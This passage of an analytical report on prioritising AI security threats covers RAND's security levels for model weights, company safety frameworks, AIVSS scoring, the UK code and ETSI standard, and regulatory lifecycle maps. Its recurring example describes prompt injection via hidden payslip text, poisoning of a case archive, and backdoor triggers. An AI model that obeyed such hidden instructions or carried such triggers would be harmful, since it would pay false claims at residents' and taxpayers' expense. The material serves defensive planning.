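The payslips matter more if the first adviser is right, and theft matters more if the second is. Either ranking holds across the full range of estimates for both. Better estimates of the cost of a theft would not settle which matters more, because the advisers disagree about frequency.

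The authority may not need to settle which adviser is right before acting. Suppose a tool that detects hidden text costs £3,000 a year and stops half of the doctored payslips. It would save £6,000 to £15,000, so it is worth buying on either adviser's estimate. Moving the case files to a separate network costs £10,000 a year and halves the chance of theft, which would save £2,000 to £3,000 on the first adviser's estimate and £20,000 to £30,000 on the second's. The authority should buy the tool now and find out more about thefts from similar offices before deciding on the network. Spending decisions should compare how much loss each control prevents for its price, because the best-value control doesn't always address the biggest threat.

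RAND's guide to securing the AI lifecycle also ranks controls instead of threats. It uses a weighted sum of threats from published lists to estimate which controls could reduce risk most. RAND offers the ranking only as a starting point, because an organisation may face different threats or already have some of the controls.

Averages also don't show how losses are spread over time. The payslips cost the authority a similar amount every year. A theft that happens once in ten years costs nothing in about nine years out of ten and at least £400,000 in the other. Krisper recommends turning simulated years, like those in Huwyler's method, into a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. An authority with £100,000 in reserve could use the curve to find the chance that a year's losses will exceed its reserve.

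Two organisations with the same curve may reasonably choose differently. Wall illustrates this with a model of earthquake damage over 20 years. A manager who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss should look for ways to reduce the risk, but one who is comfortable with costs up to about 28 units need not.

The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. The £400,000 might cover letters to residents, legal claims and repairs, but not the money a resident loses to a fraudster who has her bank statements. An authority that leaves out residents' losses will rank theft too low. A government deciding which protections to require has even more reason to include them.

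### Planning for a particular attacker

For some threats, the range of plausible frequencies is too wide for the calculation to help much. For example, no one has a useful record of how often foreign intelligence services steal the weights of the most capable AI models. The alternative is to choose an attacker, work out what that attacker could do, and protect the system against those actions.

In AI security, this approach comes largely from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. They identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories that range from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. Only five of the 38 are specific to AI.

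RAND also defined five categories of attacker by their resources, and five matching security levels. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the attacker definitions:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | Examples of protections added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A second login check; access logs |
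| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
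| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state powers | A completely isolated network |

The researchers decided which protections belong at which level by asking experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker. If an attack scored above 1 for criminal syndicates but not for weaker attackers, they assigned the protections against it to SL3. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably feasible only for the two strongest categories of attacker. A company that doesn't expect a state to attack it can therefore defend against those eight later.

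Higher levels are much more demanding. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024, RAND concluded that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND defines even an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 protections would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The method is therefore least certain for the attackers who could do the most harm. Some experts also wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

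The categories may also be going out of date, since RAND measured attackers by people and money. In the UK AI Security Institute's December tests, a model took over a hardened network for a median of $168, although nobody was defending it. If models can also replace skilled staff in real attacks, a criminal with a $10,000 budget might do what RAND expected of a team of ten. RAND scored feasibility as of 2024 and warned that it could change substantially.

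Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. They list 44 ways to steal these insights, including getting a researcher to talk at a conference. A thief can use a model immediately after stealing its weights, but needs enough computers and skilled staff to use a stolen training technique, which can then improve every later model. A company might reasonably aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

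Neither study determines which level a company should choose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their method identifies what an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a certain insight against a certain attacker, so someone still has to decide whether that attacker is worth stopping.

RAND's security levels fit the benefits authority poorly. RAND left out poisoning and most prompt injection because thieves rarely need them to steal weights. It also saw no point in guarding copies of a published model, but the authority needs to protect its fine-tuned version, which could reveal applicants' details. And because RAND puts insiders in the same category as criminal syndicates, the authority would need SL3 to guard against one disgruntled caseworker, which it could hardly afford. It would do better to borrow RAND's attacker descriptions and decide separately what an applicant,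 a caseworker and a criminal gang could do.

### The levels that AI companies state

Most large AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will respond as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them, and all but the one from the Korean company Naver include protection of model weights. Developers usually reason that a more capable model needs protection against stronger attackers. For example, if a criminal gang stole a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the theft would endanger many people outside the company.

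According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework called for security generally aligned with RAND's levels SL2, SL3 or SL4 but did not specify the measures. OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples of security controls.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 included a security standard called ASL-3, part of the company's own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company also promised to pause if it could not implement the required protections before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that some protections, including a RAND security level, now depend on other companies matching them. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 protections still apply to Anthropic's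 models and must now cover insiders. The company's recommendations for the industry include SL4.

Anthropic's reason is that a company that holds back alone might fall behind less careful rivals, which would also be bad for safety. This is a serious argument about whether to pause, but a weaker one about theft, because a stolen model is just as dangerous whether or not the thief could have stolen a competitor's. The exception is if rivals have equally capable models with poor security, since a thief would then steal from them instead.

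Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a section on these reviews.

Outside review matters because "aligned with SL3" is a loose claim. RAND did not intend its lists of protections as a complete standard or a test of compliance, so a company can say it is aligned with a level while leaving out protections it considers unsuitable. A customer or regulator would learn more if the company said which attacker it is defending against, which protections it left out, and what happened when an outside team tried to steal the weights.

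### Scoring single vulnerabilities

Security teams also have to rank individual software flaws, often hundreds at a time. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as how an attacker can reach the flaw, what access they need first, and how much they could damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 scores damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems that an attacker could reach through it. This is useful for assessing agents, since a flaw in the benefits assistant could affect the payments system.

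Severity is only part of risk. A flaw with a score of 9.8 on a computer the authority has disconnected may matter less than one with a score of 6 in the form where strangers upload files. RAND counted almost 30,000 flaws with scores of 9 or more over a decade, or roughly 3,000 a year. Of the flaws discovered in 2022, a public database RAND consulted listed at least 186, of any severity, that attackers had used. The database probably misses some, but attackers seem to ignore most critical flaws.

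An old flaw can also be more dangerous than a new one with a higher score. RAND describes how criminals used a program called SamSam between 2015 and 2018 to exploit flaws identified in 2010–2012 in systems whose owners had never installed the updates. The criminals reportedly earned $5.9 million.

OWASP is developing a version for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March. It starts with the CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for the agent's powers:

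uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

An assessor rates the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as its autonomy, tools and memory. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

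Suppose the software that reads payslips has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, a published method of attack and no effective protection. An assessor gives the benefits assistant 1 for autonomy, because it approves payments on its own, and 1 for language, because written text directly drives its actions. The assistant gets 0.5 each for tools, use of context, unpredictability and opacity, and 0 for the other four factors. The total is 4, so the uplift is 5 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.94 and the AIVSS score is 6.9, or "medium".

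A second assessor might give the assistant 0.5 for memory because it keeps track of a claim while processing it, which would raise the score to 7.2, or "high". OWASP advises users to ignore small differences within a band but act on those that cross a boundary, so half a point on one factor could raise the flaw's priority. OWASP also warns against averaging the scores because they only rank flaws. But the formula adds and multiplies ratings, so Krisper's objection to grids applies to it too.

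Severity and risk also differ in how much mitigations reduce them. The £200 payment limit might cut the loss from a successful attack from thousands of pounds to £200, but the mitigation factor lowers an AIVSS score by at most a third. OWASP calls this one-third maximum provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

A score's breakdown is more useful than its total. If most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent instead of focusing on the software flaw. For the benefits assistant, this could mean a lower payment limit or more human checks. OWASP is also working on a decision tree to help organisations turn scores into actions that suit their circumstances.

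### Attackers who adapt and losses without precedent

An organisation's response to any threat ranking can make that ranking out of date. If the authority buys the tool that detects white text, applicants may switch to pale grey text or hide instructions in a tenancy agreement. The tool would then save less than the £6,000 to £15,000 that the authority expected. Estimates based on last year's incidents work better for fires than for attacks, because attackers adapt to defences.

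One reply is to rank attackers' goals before their methods. The applicant wants an undeserved payment, so the authority should ask what the applicant would try next if the first trick failed. A daily cap on unreviewed payments limits the loss no matter which document contains the instruction. RAND's levels extend this idea by covering many routes to the same asset, because strong protection against hackers doesn't help if a thief can bribe an employee. RAND also assumes attackers have methods missing from its list, which is one reason for requiring several independent layers.

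Past attack frequencies are a weak guide because they share the limits of incident records generally, and they are least reliable for the most capable attackers. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never learns about the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know of. An analyst who counted only publicly known attacks would therefore consistently underestimate the threat from these attackers.

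Planning for a stated attacker reduces the need for these frequencies but still requires judgement. RAND's feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and they reflect both whether an attacker could use a method and whether it would be willing to. A company that chooses SL3 over SL4 has also decided, at least implicitly, that a state operation is too unlikely, or too expensive to stop, to justify the extra protection.

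The hardest cases are rare losses so large that they dominate the average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI developer thinks the theft of its weights could lead to a catastrophe costing £100 billion, and that all its other threats together cost £20 million a year. If the chance of the catastrophe is one in 10,000 a year, its expected annual cost is £10 million, half that of everything else. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected cost is £100 million, five times that of everything else. The developer could not work out from past incidents which chance is right.

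People are also bad at judging small probabilities. Wall cites research in which people treated probabilities below about 5% as zero, so experts filling in a grid might dismiss both figures. But very large losses do happen. RAND cites estimates that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through many organisations, cost more than $10 billion in total. An average of annual losses from earlier years would have given little warning of a loss that large.

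For losses like these, naming the attacker to defend against is probably better than claiming to know the average loss. A developer can say that it intends to withstand a criminal syndicate but not a top-priority state operation, and outsiders can argue about whether that is enough. But planning for the strongest imaginable attacker could justify almost any expense, as well as restrictions that make research much slower. The developer should therefore also say what the next level of protection would cost and what it would have to give up.

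For more ordinary threats, organisations should publish their estimates as ranges, with reasons. They can leave out details that would help an attacker, such as which server is unpatched. Nobody can correct the benefits authority if it says only that theft of its case files is a "medium" risk. But if it says it expects a theft once every 10 to 100 years, a national agency with reports from hundreds of similar offices can tell it which end of that range is closer, and the authority can then decide whether to pay for the separate network.

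## Turning threat analysis into guidance and standards

Few offices the size of the benefits authority will estimate the cost of every threat to an AI assistant. Most will follow a list of protections written by someone else, so it matters how the writers of such lists turn threats into requirements. The UK is a good example because its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its threat studies, a draft code, a summary of the objections and the final code, which ETSI then turned into a European standard.

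### The British studies

DSIT's evidence came mainly from four studies that it commissioned and published in May 2024. The most detailed, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), is a risk assessment by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University. The researchers reviewed 100 publications, spoke to two experts and five of Grant Thornton's clients, and sorted the vulnerabilities into four phases: design, development, deployment and maintenance. They labelled a vulnerability "AI" if it arises only because a system uses AI, "software" if it would exist anyway, and "AI/software" if either could cause it.

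The assessment lists 32 vulnerabilities. Eleven are labelled "AI", six "software" and 15 both, so about two-thirds at least partly concern ordinary software. The labels are rough, though. The researchers labelled insider threats only as "AI", although a dishonest caseworker could misuse any computer system. They gave both labels to the theft of a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), even though only AI systems have one.

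The researchers chose not to rank the vulnerabilities because they thought a ranking would be subjective and found no literature to base one on. They also collected 23 case studies, but DSIT acknowledges that only a few were real incidents and the rest were demonstrations. DSIT therefore had a long list of vulnerabilities and very little evidence of which ones most needed a requirement.

The other three studies covered research, advice and business practice. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* considered only risks involving a malicious attacker, not accidents. Of the 415 sources its researchers analysed in full, 28% came from industry. *Cyber Security for AI recommendations*, by the AI security company Mindgard, gathered 45 different recommendations from 67 sources.

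DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which also contains the draft code, reports a survey by the research firm IFF of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI and 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected particular security features from AI suppliers, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. DSIT concludes that businesses lack knowledge. That is probably true of many, but a business that protected its AI systems through its ordinary security programme could also have reported having no practices specifically for AI.

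DSIT based the draft code on guidelines that the NCSC and CISA had published in November 2023, and released it on the same day as the risk assessment. DSIT says the studies informed the code, but they probably helped more with checking and justifying the requirements than with writing them.

### What the consultation changed

DSIT received 123 responses, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Among those who answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

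These percentages count responses, many of which came from trade bodies that represent numerous companies. One of these bodies, techUK (2024), which represents British technology companies, was less enthusiastic than respondents overall, reporting that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. Respondents were also divided over whether the draft was detailed enough to improve security: 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. DSIT described the 45% as a majority. It kept the code short and commissioned a separate implementation guide.

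Some requirements became weaker after the consultation and others stronger. In the table, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The final wording comes from DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final code, January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data from public sources | Shall validate that it will not compromise security | Shall document where it came from and how the model uses it | Weaker |
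| Model outputs | Shall have effective safeguards outside the AI | Should make human oversight possible | Weaker |
| Testing | Should include red teaming or similar attacks | Should use independent security testers | Weaker |
| Recovery after an attack | Shall be able to restore a known good state | Should be able to restore one | Weaker |
| Checksums for model files | Should record them | Shall release them to others who use the files | Stronger |
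| Risks found in the analysis | Should seek to apply controls | Shall apply controls, taking cost into account | Stronger |
| Retirement | No principle | Shall securely delete data and configuration details | New |

The change to model outputs matters most for the benefits assistant. Under the draft, the authority would have needed a safeguard that did not depend on the model, such as a payments system that enforces the £200 limit. DSIT rewrote the principle because some respondents had misunderstood it and others thought it too burdensome. The final code keeps part of the protection by requiring organisations to give an AI system only the permissions it needs. But the assistant needs permission to approve payments, so this rule alone would not stop it from approving a false claim.

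DSIT dropped red teaming because no agreed international framework for it existed. This is a fair objection to requiring a particular method, but the draft only recommended red teaming.

Consultation helped fill a gap in the risk assessment, which ended with maintenance and so did not examine what happens to a model after an organisation stops using it. After respondents pointed this out, DSIT added a thirteenth principle to cover retirement. It rejected many other suggestions, including ones on bias and ethics, as outside the scope of security, although the risk assessment had listed deliberate "bias injection" as a vulnerability. The code's provisions on poisoning would cover unfair decisions that a caseworker planted in the archive, but not those that caseworkers had made in good faith.

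### The European standard

ETSI published the code's requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a European standard, EN 304 223, that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the European standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has almost the same text as the UK code, with 72 provisions under 13 principles.

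Anyone who claims to meet the standard has to satisfy every provision that says "shall". A "should" provision is advice. Neither word creates a legal duty by itself, because the standard is voluntary, but a customer could write it into a contract. Sorting the 72 provisions by their wording shows where ETSI was firm:

| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only a "should" |
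|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
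| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates; 12. Monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance, the phase in which an organisation would notice most attacks, is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements. The principle on monitoring has one requirement, to log what the system and its users do. Analysing the logs is only a recommendation, so the authority could satisfy this principle without doing it.

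Some requirements are also too broad to test. One requires developers and operators to ensure that a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Nobody can promise this for prompt injection, and according to the standard, AI systems will remain riskier than other software even with controls in place. An assessor would have to decide whether the organisation had made a reasonable effort. Another provision lets operators choose controls based on cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance", which an authority could use to justify accepting a risk that falls mainly on its residents.

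The standard gives duties mainly to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators put it to use, and data custodians control who may use the data and keep it accurate. The benefits authority belongs to all three groups. It would not clearly have counted as a developer under the draft code, which mentioned only organisations that create AI. DSIT added "or adapting" after the consultation, so the definition also covers anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model.

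End-users, such as the authority's caseworkers, mostly receive information and protection, though they are also required to protect sensitive data. The fifth group, "affected entities", is oddly defined as people and technologies *not directly* affected by AI systems or their decisions. Suppose a resident applies on paper and a caseworker uploads the form. The resident does not use the assistant but is directly affected if it delays the claim, and so is neither an end-user nor an affected entity. The definition looks like a drafting mistake, but it leaves the resident outside the groups that organisations should support after a security incident.

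Organisations that find the standard too general can turn to the implementation guide, which ETSI published in May 2025. For each provision, the guide describes a threat and suggests controls for several kinds of system. One of its examples, a local council's chatbot that advises on and handles planning applications, is close to the benefits assistant. If a chatbot only has to summarise text or judge its tone, the guide suggests considering a simpler program made for that task instead of a language model. The guide also allows for small teams, and in one example such a team just describes its risk assessments on a wiki page.

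### Tracing poisoned training data

DSIT and ETSI cite poisoning as one reason for having separate AI requirements, so it is a fair test of the standard. The table follows it from principle to evidence. The standard does not list this evidence, so the last column gives what an assessor could reasonably ask for.

| Principle | Provision | Possible control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Evaluate threats | Shall analyse threats; should include poisoning (5.1.3-1) | The authority lists altered case decisions in its threat model | The dated threat model and a record of reviews |
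| 5. Protect assets | Shall check and clean data, and do so again when feedback changes the model (5.2.1-4.1) | Staff compare archived decisions with payment records before fine-tuning | The mismatches they found and what they did about them |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | Shall re-run evaluations on released models (5.2.3-3) | The authority tries the downloaded model on sample claims | The test claims, the results and the model's checksum |
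| 8. Document data | Shall record how the developer got public data, where it came from and how the model uses it (5.2.4-2); should record the source, such as a page's web address, and the date (5.2.4-2.1) | The model's publisher keeps a list of pages and collection times | The entry for a page that the assessor chooses |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Should analyse logs for signs of poisoning (5.4.2-2) | The authority compares approval rates from month to month | Unusual changes and the explanation for each |

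Suppose a security company discovers that someone altered a popular web page and that the altered version was online from 3 to 10 February. A publisher whose records give the page's address and show that it was copied on 5 February would know that its training data contains the altered version, but one that recorded only "public web pages, collected in winter" couldn't tell. The vaguer record might still pass, because recording the address and date is only recommended.

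Even the better record helps only after the model has learned from the altered page, and only if somebody discovers the attack. ETSI notes that developers will probably find poisoned data after training "if at all". A developer with text from millions of pages could not honestly have met the draft code's seemingly safer duty to validate public data, since a poisoned page can look harmless. A reasonable compromise would be to require developers to record the address and date. Collection software normally has both already, so this should take little extra work.

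The authority's case archive is not public, so the provision on public data does not cover it. The main protection is the duty to check and clean data, but paperwork alone won't show whether the checks work. An assessor could find out by altering 20 decisions in a copy of the archive and asking staff to run their usual checks. If staff found only three of the altered decisions, the checks would be protecting the archive poorly, even if the records were in order.

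Re-running evaluations would also miss most hidden triggers, because few tests would happen to contain one, so the authority would still need to limit what the assistant can do.

Other documents deal with poisoning more directly. ASD's ACSC (2025) and its partners have published guidance on securing data during the development, testing and deployment of AI systems. A draft European standard for high-risk AI, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning. It also covers poisoning in components that a developer gets from someone else, such as a model the authority downloads.

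### The American approach

The United States has mainly adapted security frameworks that organisations already use, rather than writing a separate AI standard. The best known is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists desirable outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, describes what AI changes about each outcome. It also proposes a priority for each, so an organisation can see which parts of its existing programme need attention soonest.

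NIST is also developing control overlays for AI systems. An overlay adapts a selection of controls from NIST's large security catalogue, which US federal agencies use, to a particular situation. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for five cases: using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. Both projects began as drafts, so organisations should check for later versions before relying on the details.

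For example, a long-standing control limits each account to the access it needs. An overlay could explain that an AI agent's tools count as access and that the agent needs its own account. At the benefits authority, the security team would probably recognise the control, and the auditors would already know how to check an account's permissions.

An overlay is less useful to organisations that do not already use the catalogue. A small office would have to learn a large general system to find the few parts that concern AI, whereas it could read ETSI's requirements in an hour. Like STRIDE, starting from existing controls also makes it easy to overlook a threat that does not resemble an older one, such as an instruction hidden in a payslip.

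Organisations can use more than one approach. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that ETSI has mapped its requirements to NIST's profile and Singapore's guidelines. A company that sells in several countries could therefore reuse some of its evidence, though it would still need to check whether matched requirements are equivalent.

### Starting from the use

*Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises organisations to consider first how sensitive their intended use of AI is. It then recommends choosing a system whose security, complexity and openness to inspection suit that use, and adjusting the system's autonomy to the risk. Agencies from 18 other countries co-signed the document, including Germany's BSI and the UK's NCSC.

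ANSSI describes five main scenarios: an attack on the computers that host the AI, an attack through a supplier, an attack that spreads through connections to other systems, human or organisational failure, and wrong answers caused by poisoned training data. It judges that poisoning takes considerable effort, because developers have become better at resisting it, but can be especially dangerous in health or physical security. ANSSI gives no figures to support this, but even a rough statement about difficulty is more informative than the UK's unranked list.

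Under this approach, the benefits authority's eligibility chatbot might need little more than ordinary web security. For the assistant that pays claims, ANSSI's checklist recommends limiting automated critical actions on other systems and preparing a way to work without AI. Caseworkers could then keep paying urgent claims by hand if the authority had to suspend the assistant.

Organisations judge the sensitivity of their own systems, and they can get it wrong. In the IFF survey, 14% of the businesses without AI-specific practices said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive. Some were probably right, but a tool that summarises emails will process whatever people send, including medical letters and passwords. A common baseline protects against this kind of mistake, but it can be excessive for a harmless chatbot and insufficient for an agent that moves money. The authority should therefore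 treat ETSI's requirements as a minimum and add controls according to risk.

### Whether AI security needs its own rules

DSIT argues that AI needs its own code because it differs from other software in ways that matter for security, including data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and the way organisations manage data. The best argument for this is that an organisation can meet every ordinary security requirement and still have no defence against attacks on its AI. The benefits authority could have strong passwords, prompt updates, good backups and an encrypted archive, and its assistant could still follow instructions hidden in white text on a payslip. An auditor with a conventional checklist would have no reason to ask about this. Under a separate standard, somebody would have to ask, and a small buyer like the authority could cite the standard in a contract instead of inventing its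 own questions for a supplier.

The Five Eyes agencies take the opposite view in their May guidance on agents and want organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks. ENISA also recommends building on existing practices. The best argument for this approach is that most ways into an AI system are old ones. Two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in DSIT's own assessment at least partly concern ordinary software, and few of the ways RAND listed to steal a model's weights are specific to AI. A separate AI programme could divert a small security team's attention from stolen passwords to exotic attacks. It could also create gaps, for instance if the AI team and the network team each assumed the other was watching the payments server.

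Separate rules also give organisations more codes to follow. DSIT expects organisations that follow the AI code to follow its codes on software and cyber governance too, and the number of codes confused some respondents to the consultation.

In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. DSIT calls its AI code an "addendum" to the software code, and after the consultation it rewrote several provisions to fit into existing training and software security. The Five Eyes agencies wrote a whole document about agents. Both sides accept that AI needs some additional controls, and they differ mainly over whether those controls should have a separate standard.

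The case is stronger for sharing security management but testing AI separately. The authority should have one security team, one inventory and one incident plan, because an attacker can move from a stolen password to the assistant and back. But its audit should include questions that apply only to AI, such as whether text in a document can act as an instruction to the assistant. If the audit covers these questions only under a general heading like "input validation", an auditor who knows only conventional software may pass the system after testing the upload form.

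### Evidence that the guidance works

DSIT's studies found vulnerabilities, but its case for the code rests mainly on the fact that many governments and companies recommended similar protections. This agreement makes it less likely that the code omits something obvious, but organisations that copy each other's advice can all make the same mistake. Mindgard set out to determine "where possible" how well the recommendations work in practice, but DSIT's summary of the findings reports only how many recommendations there were and how much they overlapped.

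There is also little data on cost. Of 65 organisations that answered the question, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, but very few supplied any data. DSIT replied that it believed the harm from a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. That is plausible for an organisation likely to suffer a serious attack, but it doesn't show that each of the 72 provisions is worth its cost to a council with one security officer.

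In 2024, DSIT said it intended to monitor how many organisations took up the code and whether it had the desired effect. A study of the British market that it later commissioned found a significant number of firms whose services match parts of the code. This shows that organisations could buy help, but not how many have done so or whether they are safer. A later review, led by Lancaster University at DSIT's invitation, found that the problem extends beyond models. Its lead author, Edward Austin, calls for more research on securing AI systems throughout their lifecycle in the university's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*.

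ETSI's companion document on how to assess a system against the standard, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. That month ETSI also published TS 104 008, which covers systems that change over time. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) describes it as a framework for continuous auditing. This suits AI better than a single inspection because further fine-tuning can invalidate an earlier result.

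ETSI's earlier security standard for internet-connected consumer devices also has a companion test method. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's BSI as saying that the method makes test results comparable. The UK's 2018 voluntary code for such devices later became the basis for legal requirements. But the ETSI standard deals with weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, which a tester can check in minutes. Because testers cannot check a model for every possible trigger, a certificate for an AI system would be weaker evidence of whether an attack would succeed.

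Counting incidents won't show whether the standard works either, because organisations that follow it should keep better logs and so notice more attacks. A fairer test would be to help a randomly chosen half of a group of similar councils implement the standard, then have the same testers attack all of them. The testers could measure how many false payments they obtained, how many altered records staff found and how long each council took to stop the attacks. They could also record which provisions made a difference, giving ETSI a reason to change a "should" to a "shall" or remove a requirement that achieves nothing.

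## Whether legal duties fall where the risks arise

A law with fines is harder to ignore than a voluntary standard like ETSI's, so it matters more whether its duties apply at the stages where risks arise. An analyst can check this with a lifecycle map by placing each provision at the stage whose activities it governs and marking where harm originates. If a lot of harm starts at a stage with few provisions, the rules may have a gap.

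If a law required the authority to log every payment the benefits assistant makes, that duty would apply while the assistant is in use. The logs would help staff trace a payment caused by white text on a payslip. They would help much less with altered decisions in the case archive, because the assistant learned from those before it made its first payment.

Harm is sometimes best prevented at a different stage from the one where it begins, though. The authority can't stop applicants from hiding text, and it can't search the model's weights for a trigger, but a payment limit reduces the loss from both. When a stage has few provisions, the analyst should check what controls at other stages can do before recommending a new rule.

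### A map of 33 provisions

Batzolis and colleagues did an audit of this kind with their 32-stage model. They covered the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI; the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from NIST; and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. They sorted the provisions into nine categories. Three, including risk management and ethics, apply throughout the lifecycle. The other six contain 33 provisions and belong mainly to particular stages.

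They also labelled each of the 33 provisions as decision-shaping or evidence-producing. Decision-shaping provisions affect choices such as which data to collect or what a model should be able to do. Evidence-producing provisions lead to documents, logs and reports.

| Part of the lifecycle | Categories | Examples from the AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model | Data governance; model safety and alignment | Quality of training data (Article 10) | 10 of 11 provisions shape decisions |
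| From release to use | Transparency and documentation; regulatory compliance; human oversight; incident response | Technical documentation (Article 11); logging (Article 12) | All 22 provisions require evidence |

Batzolis and colleagues conclude that regulators have the least visibility into the stages where choices matter most. Choices about data and training are hard to reverse once training ends, but most of the evidence an outsider could inspect appears around release and use. An organisation could therefore satisfy every later requirement despite poor early choices that nobody checked. The benefits authority, for instance, might keep complete logs of an assistant that had learned from a corrupted archive.

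Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 300 works in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* and reached a similar view. They argue that developers treat governance as an afterthought. Neither group measured how often unchecked early choices have led to harm.

### Three handoffs of responsibility

The map also has three points at which responsibility passes from one group to another. To follow them for the benefits assistant, suppose the authority is in an EU country. Its assistant would almost certainly be "high-risk" under the Act, which applies that term to systems with certain sensitive uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

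| Handoff | What should pass across | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Data to model | Records of where the data came from, bias assessments, consent documents, a summary of the training data | Staff who keep the case archive tell the people fine-tuning the model which old decisions are unreliable |
| Model to distribution | Technical documentation and, for a high-risk system, a declaration that it meets the requirements | The company publishes its model, and the authority downloads it |
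| Distribution to application | Day-to-day accountability, including human oversight and logging | The authority puts the assistant into use, and caseworkers supervise it |

**Data to model.** Nobody outside the organisation checks that the records are complete before training starts. In the benefits example, this handoff happens twice, first inside the company that trained the original model and then inside the authority. In a small office, the same person might keep the archive and run the fine-tuning. No records would then need to change hands, so missing records might go unnoticed.

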